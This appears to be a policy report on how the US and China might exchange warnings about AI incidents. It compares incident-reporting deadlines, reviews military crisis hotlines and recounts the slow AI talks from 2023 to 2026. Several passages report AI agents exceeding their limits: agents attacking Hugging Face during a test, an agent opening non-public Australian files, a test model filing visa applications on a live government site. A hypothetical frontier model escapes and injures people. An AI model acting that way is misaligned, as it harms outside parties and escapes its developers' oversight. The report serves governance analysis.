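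Congress has passed no comparable law for AI developers. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, to work out how. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A White House statement can put a lot of pressure on a company that sells to the government, but punishing a company for staying silent would normally require a statute or a rule made under one. A 2022 law known as CIRCIA provides for serious cyber incidents at critical infrastructure to be reported within 72 hours, under a rule that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must issue. The law places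 that duty on the victim, not on the company whose AI agent broke in.

Several bills would fill the gap, and they would send the reports to different places. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. It covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill would apparently not have required OpenAI to report that breach, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

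A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would send major incident reports to the Commerce Department and override some state reporting laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would also stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers, but one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that keeps stricter state laws.

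By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what shape the next Congress's work on AI will take.

### What Chinese network operators have to report

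China's national measures on reporting network security incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and business applications within them, with negative effects on "the nation, society, and economy", in the law firm DLA Piper's English rendering (2025). The cause can be human error, an attack, a software defect or a natural disaster, so a hospital whose database goes down does not have to work out whether an AI agent was responsible before reporting it.

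The reporting duty applies to anyone who builds or operates a network in China, or provides services through one. According to the Cyberspace Administration's question-and-answer guide to the measures (2025), operators must report an incident affecting critical information infrastructure to the police and the authority for that sector within one hour. Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own cybersecurity office, and everyone else has four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office. If an incident falls into the top two of the four severity grades, the receiving office must pass it to the national level within another half hour for critical infrastructure, or another hour in other cases.

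China's required incident reports would be much more useful in an emergency than California's. Under the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, in China Law Library's unofficial translation, a report must cover the affected systems, the time and place, the impact, the measures taken, the suspected cause, the vulnerabilities exploited and any request for help. An operator who does not yet know the cause can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. A full analysis is due within 30 days of the incident's resolution. Late or false reports that lead to serious harm bring heavier penalties. An operator who took reasonable precautions and reported on time may get a reduced penalty or none.

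In the Chengdu example, the hospital notices the outage at 6 a.m. If its systems count as critical infrastructure, it must report by 7 a.m., and the national authorities must be told by 7:30 if the outage falls into one of the top two grades. If they don't, the provincial office must be told by 10 a.m. and Beijing by 11 a.m., when the database is already working again. The grade could easily be in dispute. An apparent 2023 draft of the grading guide puts an outage of an entire critical infrastructure system in the highest grade only if it lasts six hours, and this one lasts five.

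These rules mention neither AI nor harm abroad. A Chinese developer whose AI agent enters an American hospital's computer systems has not obviously harmed China's "nation, society, and economy", so the developer could argue that it has nothing to report. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI do require providers to act and report to the authorities when they find illegal content or users who break the law with their service. But these measures set no deadline in hours, and they exempt systems that a developer has not offered to the public in China, so they would not cover a model that escaped from an internal test.

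Chinese officials have ways to get the information anyway, because the Cyberspace Administration has considerable leverage over any company that needs its approval to launch a product, but the officials would have to know what to ask about.

### How long each capital would wait

The two countries' clocks start at slightly different points, but all of them start when someone notices the problem and not when it begins.

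| Rule | First report due | National government must hear |
|---|---|---|
| California, ordinary case | 15 days, to the state | No deadline |
| New York from January 2027, ordinary case | 72 hours, to the state | No deadline |
| Both states, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours if that authority is federal, otherwise no deadline |
| China, critical infrastructure | 1 hour | 1.5 hours, top two grades |
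| China, central government bodies | 2 hours | 3 hours, top two grades |
| China, other operators | 4 hours | 5 hours, top two grades |

For a serious incident covered by the rules, the Chinese government would have to be notified within 1.5 to 5 hours. The shortest wait for the U.S. government is 24 hours, with no upper limit.

Suppose that in March 2027 an American company loses control of a frontier model, which disables a Chinese power company's control system and injures several people. The developer and the power company discover this at the same time. Beijing must be told within an hour and a half. The developer must notify New York's regulator within three days and California's emergency office within 15 days. If people are still in danger, it must alert some authority within 24 hours, but that could be a local police department. Beijing would probably call first, and the American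 who answered might know nothing about the incident. An honest "we are looking into it" would sound evasive to a caller who had spent the day dealing with the power cut.

If a Chinese company's AI agent disabled an American power company, China's short reporting deadlines would help much less. The harmed network would be in the United States and the Chinese developer may have no duty to report, so Beijing might hear about the incident from Washington.

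An incident channel works only if the government of the company that caused the problem learns of it early, and neither country has a rule that ensures this. China's rules work well when China is the victim, while U.S. state laws work slowly when an American company is the source.

### How long two real incidents took

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were the likely attackers. It made this public on 21 July, by Broadband Breakfast's dates. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack for at least four days before OpenAI recognised its agents' likely role. If the victim had been a Chinese platform, Beijing could have spent those four days asking Washington about an attack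 that nobody there could explain.

SB 53 probably did not require a report. Nobody was hurt, so only the clause on deceiving the developer could apply, and that clause excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI said the incident occurred during an evaluation that prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation". It is unclear whether a test of hacking also counts as a test of deception. If the clause did apply, California's deadline would have been 4 August. New York's law was not yet in force, but its deadline would have been 23 July. OpenAI made its public statement before both dates.

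The Medicare incident took far longer. An OpenAI agent opened non-public Australian files on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Depending on the day in August, OpenAI learned of it after 44 to 74 days, and the Australian government heard 10 to 40 days later. The state laws would probably not have covered this incident either, since it caused no injury. If they had, California's deadline would have fallen between 16 August and 15 September, so a report made on 10 September might still have been on time. New York's deadline would have passed by 3 September at the latest. Under both laws, the report would have gone to a state office in America, and neither law requires a company to tell the foreign government whose files its agent opened.

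If a law had required OpenAI to report within an hour of discovery, the Hugging Face case would have come to light at most a day sooner, and the Medicare case 10 to 40 days sooner. In both cases, most of the delay came before the company knew what its agents had done. A government that wants to give early warnings abroad therefore needs companies to monitor their agents well, which a reporting law alone does not ensure.

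Voluntary reporting has worked better than the weak law would suggest, at least where the victim was a friendly government. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic reported to the U.S. government that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website across May and August. The public learned of it in October. The department said that it had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems. An American company may not be as forthcoming about an incident affecting a Chinese ministry, since it might fear a Chinese investigation as well as trouble at home. Bessent has also said that developers should be liable for what their agents do. He told CNBC, in remarks carried in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, that the Hugging Face incident was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of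 agents". Liability encourages companies to prevent incidents, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to hold back a first report.

A company could also warn the victim's country directly. The Cyberspace Administration runs an incident-reporting line, 12387, with a website, email address and fax number. Under its guide, organisations and individuals may use the line, and nothing appears to exclude foreign companies. An email from the engineer in the Chengdu case might reach Chinese technicians hours before any diplomatic message. But it would carry no assurance from the American government that the intrusion was unofficial, so it could help the hospital without doing much to calm Beijing.

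### Who could staff each end

Once a report reaches a government, someone has to judge it, send a warning and answer questions about it. These tasks require legal power over the company, engineers who can read the evidence and authority to speak to the other side. The main candidates in each capital have different parts of this:

| Office | Can it make a company report? | Can its staff examine the evidence? | Can it speak for its government abroad? |
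|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Treasury | No general power over AI developers | Little AI expertise | Yes, it leads the dialogue |
| State Department | No | Little AI expertise | Yes |
| National Security Council | No | Small staff, relies on agencies | Yes, on the president's behalf |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No, it relies on voluntary agreements | Yes | On technical matters, if authorised |
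| Super Intelligence Force | It demands reports, apparently without a statute behind it | Through other agencies | Unclear |
| He Lifeng's team | Through other ministries | Little AI expertise | Yes, it leads the dialogue |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | No | Little AI expertise | Yes |
| Cyberspace Administration | Yes, with penalties | Yes | It would need a mandate |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | No | Yes, through its member institutes | No |

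The dialogue's leaders are well matched. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng run the trade talks that the AI dialogue grew out of. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September exchange on AI within economic and trade consultations. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, names He and Bessent as the leads and reports that preparations for the next round, set for 27 November, were being handled through the trade consultation mechanism. The two men know each other and can reach their presidents quickly, which would be useful in a serious emergency.

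Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng has an office that receives AI incident reports. The Treasury has cybersecurity staff for the banks but no special authority over AI developers. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent expects the dialogue to cover how to evaluate and test advanced models before their release. Bessent would have to borrow staff for that, most likely from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office. He Lifeng, a vice premier in charge of economic policy, would probably have to ask for the Cyberspace Administration's help rather than order it, because that agency answers to a Communist Party commission headed by Xi. Running an incident line through trade negotiators also exposes it to trade disputes. When the two men met in September, the tariff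 truce was due to expire on 10 November.

Elmgren and Koh's pairing of the State Department with the Chinese Foreign Ministry may also be harder to use than it looks. According to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news service, a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to "the competent authorities" on the Chinese side, whom she did not name. Chinese spokespeople often deflect questions this way, so the remark alone proves little, but together with the trade framework it suggests that the ministry was not in charge. An American diplomat who called the ministry about Chengdu might therefore lose time while the official who answered found out whom to tell.

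The Cyberspace Administration can require companies to report incidents, punish those that hide them and draw on CNCERT, the national emergency response centre whose website receives the reports. No American office combines these powers. CAISI can test models, but only with the developers' consent. President Trump's executive order of 2 June gives agencies up to 30 days of early access to advanced models if a developer agrees and rules out mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains.

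CISA is probably the closest American counterpart to CNCERT, because both help organisations that have suffered an intrusion. If Beijing warned Washington that a Chinese agent was inside an American water utility, CISA would be an obvious agency to help the utility look for it. Representative Josh Gottheimer has questioned whether CISA has enough staff, technology and money for such work, and Senate appropriators have proposed increasing its funding and protecting its staffing.

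CAISI and the China AI Safety and Development Association both deal with the safety of advanced models, but the Chinese body, launched in February 2025, is a network of universities and research institutes, not a government office. Its experts could compare testing methods with CAISI's and help agree on technical terms. In an incident, neither body could order a company in its own country to hand over its logs. The association also could not promise anything for Beijing, whereas CAISI could at least speak as part of the U.S. government.

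The Super Intelligence Force is the newest and most awkward candidate. Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it, and a senior Pentagon official is designing its reporting process. An office he leads could probably get a company's attention quickly, and it could compare the company's account with what American intelligence agencies know. But Chinese officials would have reason to wonder whether a warning from the intelligence chief was an intelligence operation, and American companies may be less willing to share details of Chinese networks with an office so close to the intelligence agencies. If this office collects the reports, Washington would do better to have a civilian agency send the warning.

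The National Security Council could settle which agency does what, since it coordinates the others and can get a decision from the president, but it is too small to staff a technical desk around the clock. Triolo expects some technical staff would have to work on notification full time, either in existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. For now, an American company with an urgent report could reasonably call the state of California, CISA, CAISI or the Super Intelligence Force, but none of them has a published duty to pass the report to the Treasury, whose secretary leads the talks with Beijing.

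## How existing U.S.-China military channels have worked in crises

The American and Chinese governments have had official crisis links since 1998, most of them between their militaries. In most of the serious crises since then, Chinese officials did not answer or refused American calls. Some of their reasons apply only to ships and aircraft near China's coast, but others would apply equally to a warning about a stray AI agent.

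### What the two countries already have

The oldest link is a secure telephone line between the two presidents. Officials signed the agreement on it in Beijing on 29 April 1998 (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, *Executive Agreements Database*). It was announced as a way for leaders to talk "rapidly, directly and candidly whenever the need should arise" (quoted in Freeman and McFarland 2026, *Seatbelts for Speeders*). Either president can call, but the other does not have to answer. In 2013 the governments announced a similar line for the presidents' special representatives, but it is unclear whether it ever came into service (Stokes and Cooper 2020, *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*).

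The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the defence ministers signed in January 1998, provides for meetings but not an emergency line. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998) calls for an annual meeting of two or three days. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which includes civilian officials and officers who work at sea. The two sides take turns as host and must agree on the agenda. Suggested topics include search and rescue and how ships should communicate when they meet. Expert working groups study particular questions. Either side can propose a special meeting through its defence attaché, but the other must consent, so the agreement does not oblige either side to talk after a collision.

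The Defense Telephone Link connects the Pentagon with the Chinese defence ministry. Washington first suggested it in 2003 (Seed Daily, *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline*) and announced a formal agreement on 29 February 2008 (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). In the first test call that April, Defense Secretary Robert Gates congratulated his counterpart on a promotion (*Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, 2008).

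A 2015 annex, available from the USC U.S.-China Institute, explains how to arrange a call. The side requesting a call sends a written proposal with both speakers' names and titles, the reason for the call, and a preferred and an alternative time. Elmgren and Koh mention only the ordinary rule of 48 hours' notice, but in a crisis either side may ask for a call without notice. In the Chengdu example, at 3:30 on Wednesday morning, the Pentagon could therefore have requested an immediate call instead of waiting until Friday. However, the other side may refuse and has 24 hours to reply, with no shorter limit for a crisis.

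The first of two 2014 memoranda, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America Department of Defense* (2014), concerns "notification of major military activities", but its two original annexes cover briefings on policy documents, such as white papers, and invitations to watch exercises. Neither requires a warning about an actual operation. Notices go between the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Chinese defence ministry's Foreign Affairs Office. Colonels or civilian equivalents from these offices review the past year's notices at an annual meeting. Participation is voluntary, and either side can withdraw in writing. The 2015 rules for telephone calls are a later annex to this memorandum.

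The other memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), sets rules for naval ships and military aircraft that meet at sea or in the air. Crews apply the rules themselves, so neither government has to arrange a call. A 2015 addition asks aircrews to keep a safe distance, communicate clearly and avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", according to The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*.

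### What happened when Washington called

Freeman and McFarland describe six occasions on which American officials or crews tried to reach the Chinese side.

| Event | American approach | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: U.S. forces bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Bill Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| April 2001: an American and a Chinese aircraft collide | The U.S. ambassador calls the Foreign Ministry | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
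| 2016: a Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | Radio messages ask for the drone back | The ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| Autumn 2020: Beijing fears an American attack | Gen. Mark Milley, the top U.S. military officer, uses the Defense Telephone Link | His counterpart takes the call |
| August 2022: House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin try to reach their counterparts | Neither gets through |
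| February 2023: the U.S. military shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin asks for a call | China declines |

In 2001, a U.S. Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese J-8 fighter collided near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held all 24 of them for 11 days. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the presidential hotline also went unanswered. Freeman and McFarland mention only the ambassador's call to the ministry, so the hotline's failure in 2001 is less certain than in 1999. The maritime agreement was already three years old, but it provided only for meetings and didn't help the ambassador get an answer that day.

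On 5 August 2022 Beijing publicly cancelled scheduled military talks in response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which Beijing claims as part of China. The first three measures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) cancelled a talk between theatre commanders, the annual Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the meetings under the maritime agreement. A defence ministry spokesman, Wu Qian, called the countermeasures a "necessary warning", according to China Daily. Beijing never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link, as Elmgren and Koh point out, but the link was effectively unusable. The break in talks lasted 15 months, until President Joe Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, to restore military contacts and to talk about AI.

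The balloon crisis fell within those 15 months. Ratner (2023), a Pentagon official, told the Senate that his department asked for a call between Austin and Defence Minister Wei Fenghe immediately after the U.S. military shot the balloon down on Saturday 4 February. The following Thursday, a spokesman for China's defence ministry said in a statement carried by China Daily that the ministry had refused because the United States had attacked a civilian airship and so had not created "the required atmosphere for dialogue". The 2015 procedure allowed either side to refuse a call if it did so in writing within a day.

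The 2020 call went better because Beijing wanted the information. Chinese officials had misread a series of American actions as a possible plan to attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea, according to the International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022). Participants in Track 2 talks told American defence officials about these fears, and Milley then assured his counterpart that no attack was coming. In February 2023, the United States had already shot down the balloon, so an American explanation was of little use to Beijing.

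Chinese officers do sometimes use the telephone link. Stokes and Cooper cite a Pentagon report that the Chinese military once used it to request a call with the head of the U.S. Navy after American operations in the South China Sea. But they also cite a count of only four uses from 2008 to 2014, and an Australian analyst's claim that China twice cut the link for long periods in protest.

### A safety device or a sign of good relations

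American officials tend to see a crisis link as a safety device that should be most useful when relations are at their worst. Ratner told the Senate that lines between the two militaries were "particularly important in moments like this". The Cold War did much to shape this view. Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, and Freeman and McFarland recall that in 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises".

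Beijing has often treated contact as a sign of good relations, and the remark about "atmosphere" fits that view. According to a newspaper report relayed by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, China long opposed an agreement on military encounters because it implied hostility like the past hostility between Washington and Moscow.

Washington has not always followed its own view either. It suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2015). After 2001, the Pentagon reviewed its exchanges with China sceptically and resumed them cautiously, according to the report's 2005 edition. But those cases mostly concerned visits and talks, and suspending these is less dangerous than refusing a call in a crisis.

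Hu Bo, a maritime strategist at Peking University, makes the Chinese case against guardrails in Tsinghua CISS's *China-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2023). The two militaries meet at sea or in the air more than ten times a day, mostly near China. From Beijing's perspective, he writes, a code of conduct for these encounters would be "like giving seat belts to speeders", because it would let Washington continue the operations Beijing objects to at less risk. Hu does favor some crisis management, beginning with rules for the uncontested high seas. He also wants standing links between fleets and theatre commands, because a crisis would quickly involve their commanders.

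Other Chinese scholars see danger as a useful source of pressure. *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, by Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow, discusses several of them in translation. Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University writes that "crisis escalation is often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict". Zhang Tuosheng of Peking University describes the aim as "fighting without breaking". Both treat the 1995-96 crisis, when China fired missiles into waters off Taiwan, as a success because the show of force made Washington more careful. If fear of an accident makes American commanders back off, a reassuring phone call reduces Beijing's leverage. Yet in 2021 Zhang also called for more communication channels. Wuthnow doubts that civilian scholars' views reveal much about what senior Chinese officers think.

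Americans make a similar argument about China. Stokes and Cooper warn that Chinese leaders who feel sure the U.S. military will not escalate may push harder in confrontations short of war. But neither they nor Hu identifies a patrol or manoeuvre that went ahead because a channel made it safer, so the claim that guardrails encourage risk-taking remains a plausible theory.

Xi himself proposed both 2014 memoranda to President Barack Obama, according to the Chinese defence ministry (People's Daily Online, *Defense Ministry hails China-U.S. military mutual trust mechanisms*, 2014). This doesn't fit the seat-belt argument very well, since that argument implies that Beijing would refuse agreements on encounters. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015), Zhou, an honorary fellow at a Chinese military academy, welcomed the memorandum on encounters partly because it put the two militaries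 on equal terms, although China's was much weaker. Beijing seems quite willing to sign agreements that bring it status, and it remains free to refuse a call later. The desire for leverage explains the refused calls better than the seat-belt argument does, and so does the need for top leaders to settle on a response before anyone else speaks.

### Whether regular meetings keep a channel alive

The maritime agreement is the obvious test of Godek and Elmgren's three conditions for a lasting dialogue: regular meetings, a narrow scope and practical value. It is good evidence that a modest arrangement can survive for decades. More than 28 years after the agreement was signed, its working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026, according to China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026).

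The maritime safety consultations have not been held as regularly as the agreement requires. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002) describes the April 2002 meeting in Shanghai as the third annual one, though the agreement was then over four years old. In 2022, the consultations were among the first talks Beijing cancelled, despite their narrow scope and practical value. When the two sides do meet, Wuthnow writes, their presentations tend to dwell on the other side's wrongdoing.

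The joint staff dialogue, which the two countries' top officers agreed to in 2017, did much worse than the maritime talks. It met once before China cancelled the 2018 round in protest at American sanctions on a Chinese military department, according to Stokes and Cooper. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* lists it as disbanded. It may have failed because it lacked the maritime talks' practical purpose, or because it had only just begun when the sanctions came. The first explanation is hard to test, because the main evidence that both sides find a meeting useful is that they keep holding it.

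Godek and Elmgren are probably right about what helps a dialogue resume after a political quarrel, but the record gives little reason to think the same features keep it open during one. Officials defining an AI incident could tolerate a 15-month gap, but it would make an alert service useless. The September 2026 agreement sensibly separates the dialogue from the incident channel, so Beijing could cancel one and keep the other. But in 2022 the telephone link was also separate from the cancelled talks, and Austin and Milley still could not get through.

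### What carries over to AI

The 2020 and 2023 cases suggest that Beijing would accept a warning more readily than a demand for an explanation. The Chengdu message resembles Milley's reassurance because it tells Chinese officials something they urgently need to know. If a Chinese company's agent had entered an American water utility and Washington called to ask why, that call would be more like Austin's. Kimmel thinks an AI hotline could go unused in a politically sensitive incident, citing a call that the Chinese military did not connect. That risk seems greatest when the Chinese side would have to answer for the incident.

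A warning should also not depend on a conversation. The Defense Telephone Link arranges calls between two senior people, either of whom may be unavailable or unwilling. But the written request for a call has a space for the reason, and the sender can put the whole warning there, so the other side receives it even if it refuses the call. Freeman and McFarland favour a text link because Chinese officials below the top leadership risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government, but a junior officer could acknowledge a text without discussing it.

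A link for warning of possible satellite collisions, announced in 2015, may be a better model than the telephone. Previously, an American warning went from the military's space operations centre through the Pentagon, the State Department and the embassy in Beijing before reaching a Chinese contact. The new link connected the centre directly with a technical institute in Beijing, according to Stokes and Cooper. A similar link could carry server addresses.

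Military channels are an imperfect model for AI because ships and military aircraft are visible and belong to governments. After the EP-3 collision, both governments knew which aircraft had collided and who owned them, so they could argue about fault. With an AI agent, they may not agree that a foreign system was involved. Promises about AI agents are also harder to check. Chinese radar can confirm that an American destroyer has left, but a hospital searching its servers for a stray agent may miss a copy.

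A navy can order a captain to turn around and report what happened, but the White House has no such chain of command over an engineer at an AI company. The closest parallel at sea is probably China's maritime militia, fishing boats that work with the Chinese armed forces but are not part of the navy. Stokes and Cooper report that Beijing has resisted extending crisis mechanisms to the militia or its coast guard. So existing agreements are weakest where the state's responsibility is least clear, which is where most AI incidents would fall. But private ownership could make Beijing more willing to take a call, since an American company's blunder in Chengdu would offend it less than a naval patrol would.

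Hu's seat-belt argument is also weaker for AI. It relies on American forces coming to China's coast far more often than Chinese forces go to America's. AI agents from either country can enter the other's networks, so a warning system would protect both. A Chinese critic could still argue that American companies take the greater risks and that a channel would make those risks easier to excuse.

The most important difference is speed. In 2001, the Chinese Foreign Ministry kept the ambassador waiting for 12 hours, but the collision had already happened and the delay did not make the physical damage worse. If Beijing took 12 hours to read a warning sent at 3:30 a.m. about the Chengdu hospital, the outage would have been over for four and a half hours by the time anyone opened the message.

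## Why official AI talks moved slowly from 2023 to early 2026

The United States and China had military links that failed in crises because one side would not answer, but they had no link for AI. Between Biden and Xi's summit at Woodside in November 2023 and Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, American and Chinese officials held only one meeting devoted to AI risk, which lasted seven hours.

### One meeting and one statement in thirty months

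| Date | Step | Months since the previous step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, California | – | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | 6 | Exchange of views |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima, Peru | 6 | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | 18 | Agreement to start a new dialogue |
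| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet again | 4 | Agreement on an AI-incident channel |

The first year was not slow by the standards of U.S.-China diplomacy. The Defense Telephone Link took about five years to go from Washington's first suggestion to a formal agreement. The 18 months after Lima, over half of the time between Woodside and the September 2026 agreement, need more explaining.

AI was a minor item at the Woodside meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gives it one sentence, saying the leaders affirmed the need to improve AI safety through government talks. The leaders set up a working group on illegal drugs and named the military meetings that would resume, but they named no office, date or agenda for the AI talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result "a modest deliverable" and found the Chinese statement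 even vaguer.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, appeared convinced in private that the two countries needed an emergency channel for AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that both men authorised the effort but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

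Officials took six months to arrange the first meeting, in Geneva. The two governments announced slightly different agendas. The Americans wanted to discuss how each government understood the risks of advanced AI and what it was doing about them. The Chinese agenda covered technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). That last item left room for export controls, the U.S. rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and related technology to China. A senior White House official said beforehand that the Americans wanted to lay groundwork and did not expect major deals, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*.

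The Japan Times (2024) reported that each side sent about nine people. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. It also included officials from the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. It included officials from the science and industry ministries, the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning commission and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

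Some American commentators blame the talks' thin results on China's choice of people. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, claims that Beijing sent non-technical staff from the Foreign Ministry, but both governments' lists of participants contradict this. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes the milder claim that American technical experts faced Chinese political officials and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. This could be right about the individuals, since the Chinese list names the ministries but only one person. But Asia Society thinks both teams lacked technical expertise, and a White House official and a diplomat led the American team.

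After the meeting, each government's account included a complaint that the other's omitted. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese set out their "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" in AI and asked for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Neither government announced a second meeting or mentioned an incident channel. An August 2024 Project Syndicate commentary took the meeting as a sign that both countries would keep paying "lip service to dialogue".

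Two years later, four people who had been in the room gave the Los Angeles Times a harsher account. They said that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The newspaper does not say whether any of the four were Chinese. Their memory of high hopes is hard to reconcile with the White House official's modest aims, although officials often lower expectations in public. The Japan Times reported at the time of the talks that both delegations had stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war. These accounts are consistent if the Chinese officials worried about AI in nuclear forces but thought runaway AI was far-fetched.

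In August 2024 Sullivan spent 14 hours in meetings in Beijing. He listed work towards another round of AI talks among the topics (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024). The second round had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025, eight months after Geneva.

The two governments did make progress on nuclear weapons. In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). The United States had made that commitment on its own in 2022, but getting China to say the same in a joint statement took more than a year of negotiation, according to Sullivan's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). It took that long, he writes, because Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to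 reduce risk, and because agreeing with Washington would have put Beijing at odds with Moscow, which had opposed similar language elsewhere.

The nuclear sentence in the two presidents' Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Some later descriptions are broader, such as the Los Angeles Times calling the statement an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes the sensors and communications that tell leaders whether an attack is under way. Sun Chenghao considers a total ban on AI in that wider system unrealistic. The Chinese version of the statement, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), contains the nuclear sentence but omits one in the American version about developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

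When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement, he replied, "No, obviously not" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He later told the Los Angeles Times that he had advised the incoming team to pick up the dialogue, but that it had a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI and did not seem interested. The Geneva channel ended, as did the State Department special envoy post that Center had held.

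Proposals for more talks continued, but no official meeting took place. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested following Lima with an official dialogue on military AI. Beijing put its effort into international bodies. It released a plan for global AI governance in July 2025, and that November Xi promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos for official talks with Washington to resume, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), a newsletter on AI safety in China. On 19 May, after Trump's visit to Beijing, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a new dialogue.

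### Beijing's suspicion of limits

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". The suspicion makes sense for a country that is behind. If Chinese companies are a year behind American ones and both countries stop training larger models for six months, the Chinese companies will still be a year behind when work resumes. If the two countries instead agree never to go beyond a certain level, the Chinese companies can catch up while the American ones are held at that level. Either side could therefore see an agreement to restrict AI as a trap, depending on its terms.

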